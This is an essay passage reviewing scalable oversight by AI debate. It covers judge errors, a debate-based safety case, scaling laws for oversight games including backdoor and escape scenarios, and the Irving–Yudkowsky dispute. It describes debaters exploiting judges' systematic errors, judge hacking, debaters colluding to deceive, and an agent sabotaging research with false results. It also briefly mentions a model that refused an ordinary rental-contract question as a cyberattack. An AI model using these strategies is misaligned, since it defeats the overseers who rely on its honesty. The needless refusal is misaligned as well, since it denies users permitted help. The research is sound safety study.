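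These requirements concern the argument and the debaters, while the theory mostly assumes that the judge is reliable. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that formal analyses of debate describe a task as a computation that occasionally uses a human judgment, and treat those judgments as correct. Prover-estimator debate makes the same assumption. It can stop a debater from misrepresenting what people would conclude, but if people are systematically wrong about the small questions, even a debate that works perfectly will reproduce their mistakes.

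Zhang and colleagues instead allow the human reviewer to make mistakes. In their protocol, the reviewer runs a series of checks on a single AI system, and each check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the system does. Suppose that chance is 50% and the reviewer carries out 95% of checks correctly. A false claim would pass five checks at most about 4% of the time. A true claim would pass all five only about 77% of the time, because each check gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake.

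This limit applies to each false claim separately, so it rules out a judge like B, who accepts some kinds of falsehood every time. Zhang and colleagues likewise criticise average performance as a measure of model-based checkers because it can hide systematic failures. But their guarantee requires tasks that come with suitable checks, such as a schedule with fixed room requirements. For most questions that people hope to settle by debate, nobody knows how likely a check would be to expose a lie.

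### What a safety case needs from experiments

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The argument for trusting the agent has four parts: it has become good at debate, being good at debate implies that it is mostly honest, it will stay honest in use, and the setting can tolerate occasional errors.

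Judges matter most to the second part of the argument, that skill at debate implies honesty. For this to hold, people must correctly answer enough of the questions that trained debaters bring them at the end of a debate. Their mistakes must also be too few or too scattered for a debater to win by aiming for them. Only experiments on people can establish these premises, and existing results do not.

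The sketch also relies on exploration guarantees, assurances that training has tried enough strategies to find the best ones. These make the judge's quality more important, because a debater that explores thoroughly will find all 24 kinds of question on which judge B rewards lying, which a debater that explores poorly might never discover. The tolerance for errors has a similar weakness, since a research team might cope with false results scattered over 1% of its experiments, but not if all of them concern whether the next model is safe to release.

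*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) questions whether people can answer the smaller questions well. For example, they might have to judge whether an experiment on a specially built test model is relevant to whether another system is scheming, and how relevant it is. Experts may disagree about that, but current protocols assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly. Breaking a task down is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how far that is true of alignment research.

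The judge also has to combine the separate answers. Suppose the odds that a system is honest start at even, and each of five experiments triples them. If the experiments are independent, the odds become 243 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. If all five rely on the same flawed test model, together they may provide no more evidence than one, leaving the odds at 3 to 1, or 75%. A judge could assess every experiment correctly and still reach a dangerously confident conclusion by treating them as independent. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that debate may not work for this kind of task because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

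Shared optimism could cause the same problem. Researchers often hope a new safety scheme will work, so a debater trained on their verdicts could learn that arguments for a scheme succeed more easily than arguments against it.

### Extrapolating from current models

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is the main attempt to predict how oversight will work across larger gaps in ability. It treats oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to supervise, and a Houdini, which tries to escape supervision. In debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are the Houdinis. Matches between every pair of models give each model one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. The gap between the two players' ratings predicts the Guard's chance of winning, using the same formula as Khan and colleagues.

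The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. A 400-point lead on that scale means people should prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

They expected skill at any game to follow a line with two bends. Models below some level of ability cannot play at all, so their ratings are flat. Ratings then rise steadily with ability, and they level off once models play as well as the game allows. If *g* is general ability and the rise runs from *g*₁ to *g*₂, the rating in the middle section is

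*E*(*g*) = *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁),

where *E*₁ is the lowest rating and α is the slope. This pattern appeared in a simple counting game, in which players add between one and four to a running total and try to be the first to reach 21.

Engels and colleagues ran three-round debates, mainly on questions about common misconceptions. Judges' ratings rose with their general ability, while debaters' ratings stayed flat, so more capable judges were more accurate, but more capable debaters made the judges' task neither easier nor harder. The pattern was similar on QuALITY and a set of logic puzzles, but on a set of yes-or-no questions both ratings were mostly flat. The researchers expected debaters' ratings to stay flat because debate is adversarial, and both sides argue better as models improve. They did not reproduce Khan and colleagues' more favourable finding that judges became more accurate as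 debaters improved.

Engels and colleagues next asked how well a trusted model could supervise a much stronger one through intermediate steps. The trusted model supervises a slightly stronger model, which becomes the next supervisor, and so on. Every step has to succeed. In an invented game where both ratings rise one point for each point of general ability, and a Guard has a 300-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, crossing a 400-point gap would work out as follows:

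| Number of steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |

Smaller steps are safer individually, but a longer chain has more places to fail. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each of their games and the resulting chance of success at a gap of 400 points:

| Game | Chance of successful oversight |
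|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which villagers look for a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in a program | 10.0% |
| A simulated attempt by an AI system to escape | 9.4% |

Debate's higher baseline inflates its lead over the other games. A judge who guesses is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The estimate for debate, 51.7%, is only 1.7 points above guessing, and it levels off at about 50% as the gap grows.

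Neither the discouraging estimate nor the encouraging flat line is strong evidence about superhuman systems. The calculation assumes that the fitted lines stay straight, although the researchers' own theory predicts that they eventually bend. In the counting game, ratings levelled off once models found the best strategy, and data from weaker models alone would not have shown where that would happen. A line can also become steeper if debaters discover a new way to mislead judges. The debaters here were only instructed to argue, so their flat ratings don't show what they would learn if they were trained against the judge. In other experiments, such training led to judge hacking.

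The slope can also be misleading about what improved. In the backdoor game, stronger models won more often as Houdinis because they were better at writing backdoors that worked. Their backdoors were no harder to detect. If almost every model could write a working backdoor, the line might level off, or further gains might come from better deception.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, including their reliance on instructions to produce deceptive behaviour. They also warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. A fit to matches in which the debaters really opposed each other could not predict such cooperation.

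### Where the experiments differ from the target case

Almost every experiment uses questions with known answers, which probably makes debate look easier than it will be. If people have settled a question, somebody has usually found an explanation that people can follow, or at least a test they trust, and an honest debater can use it. The true answer to a question beyond human experts may have no explanation short enough for a judge to check.

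The gaps in ability are also small or artificial. Hiding a passage from the judge creates a gap only in knowledge. Experiments with weaker judges come closer to the case of superhuman debaters, though some weakened the judge by limiting how much it could reason. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier studies of oversight in which simple methods had seemed to succeed. They found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

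Model judges and debaters often come from the same developer, and sometimes they are copies of one model. Shared training could bias the results in either direction. A judge may find a debater's true claims convincing because both learned the same facts, which would make debate look better than it is with an unrelated judge. The two may also share mistakes that the debater fails to correct, which would make debate look worse. Khan and colleagues found that people and model judges are persuaded by different things, so testing more models does not remove the need to test people.

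Experiments also cannot include arguments that no current debater can produce. Irving said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that models could manage only a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning before their accuracy dropped sharply. People can debate for hours and exchange hundreds of points, and Irving expects superhuman systems to manage this too. Several experiments found that extra rounds did not help the judge. If the debaters had little worth adding, those results do not show whether long debates between better debaters would help or confuse a judge.

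Irving has also argued that follow-up experiments lacked the statistical power to detect obfuscated arguments. Their absence from recent transcripts is therefore only weak evidence that judges are safe from them. Training makes the problem worse because it searches many more arguments than an experiment does. If one argument in 10,000 exploits a particular weakness in the judge, an experiment with 500 arguments has about a 5% chance of including one. A training run with a million arguments would include about 100, and each success would make the next more likely.

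### Judging only the next generation

Defenders of scalable oversight can reply that nobody needs to judge an extremely superhuman debater directly. People would help supervise the first model, and each model would then judge only a slightly better successor. On this view, the small gaps between judge and debater in current experiments are the right ones to study. The DeepMind training runs, in which an existing model judged a somewhat stronger one, resemble one step of this process.

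The reply works best against random error. If a judge's verdicts are informative on average, the next model may become more accurate than the judge that trained it, just as a classifier can learn from unreliable labels. Systematic errors, however, could pass from each model to the next. A debater trained by judge B learns to argue for falsehoods on 24 kinds of question. If it comes to believe them, it will judge those questions poorly when it trains its successor. If it knows they are false, the developer has a capable but dishonest judge, which may be worse.

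Small risks also accumulate over repeated rounds of oversight. Engels and colleagues give a formula for the chance of avoiding failure in every round. If each round has a 5% chance of failure, that chance drops below half after 14 rounds. The formula assumes that rounds are independent, but a shared blind spot could make failures cluster, and catching a mistake early could make later rounds safer. One successful round therefore does not establish how a series of rounds will turn out.

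In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving said that if developers already had a perfectly aligned superintelligence, it could supervise its own training, and today's methods might be good enough. But developers have to use weaker models to guide stronger ones, and Irving said "we just don't know" whether that works.

Irving's main concern is the transition from human-level to superhuman ability, because all the available evidence comes from before it. As an example, Irving described a DeepMind chatbot that had learned not to make racist statements when answering factual questions. After the team taught it to write poetry, it was willing to write racist poems. The interviewer suggested that more capable models would generalise better. Irving agreed that they might but did not think developers should depend on it, and mentioned a recent model that had mistaken an ordinary question about a rental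 contract for a cyberattack.

Paul Christiano, another of debate's original proposers, also sees limits to improving supervision one generation at a time. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will find a solution. A person or a model would then have to judge whether that solution was sound.

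### Yudkowsky and Irving

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of mainstream plans for aligning AI, debated scalable oversight with Irving for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that they began by listing beliefs they expected to disagree about, using the height of a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky's first belief was that current human institutions, or any close to them, can't align superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

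Yudkowsky and Irving share some premises. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns perfectly from their feedback also learns the errors, and that pursuing high ratings hard enough would be fatal. Irving's work on systematic error starts from the same worry. He also told 80,000 Hours that no current method of scalable oversight definitely works at scale, even in a simplified mathematical model, and that AI development should slow down now.

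Irving and Yudkowsky disagree about whether research can overcome the problem. Irving thinks a protocol might work around a judge's errors if people can learn enough about how many there are and which questions bring them out. That makes the dispute partly empirical. Irving's approach would look much more promising if people rarely made mistakes on the questions trained debaters choose, and if important conclusions usually had several independent lines of support. Yudkowsky's pessimism would be easier to defend if debaters kept finding new shared errors as fast as researchers corrected old ones.

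Irving's new organisation, Resolution, plans to study such problems through theory and small experiments designed to reproduce obstacles expected only in superhuman systems. The physics debates did something similar by accident, when people discovered obfuscated arguments years before models could produce them. Such an experiment can show that a protocol fails, but a pass is weaker evidence of safety because researchers can only test for obstacles they have already thought of.
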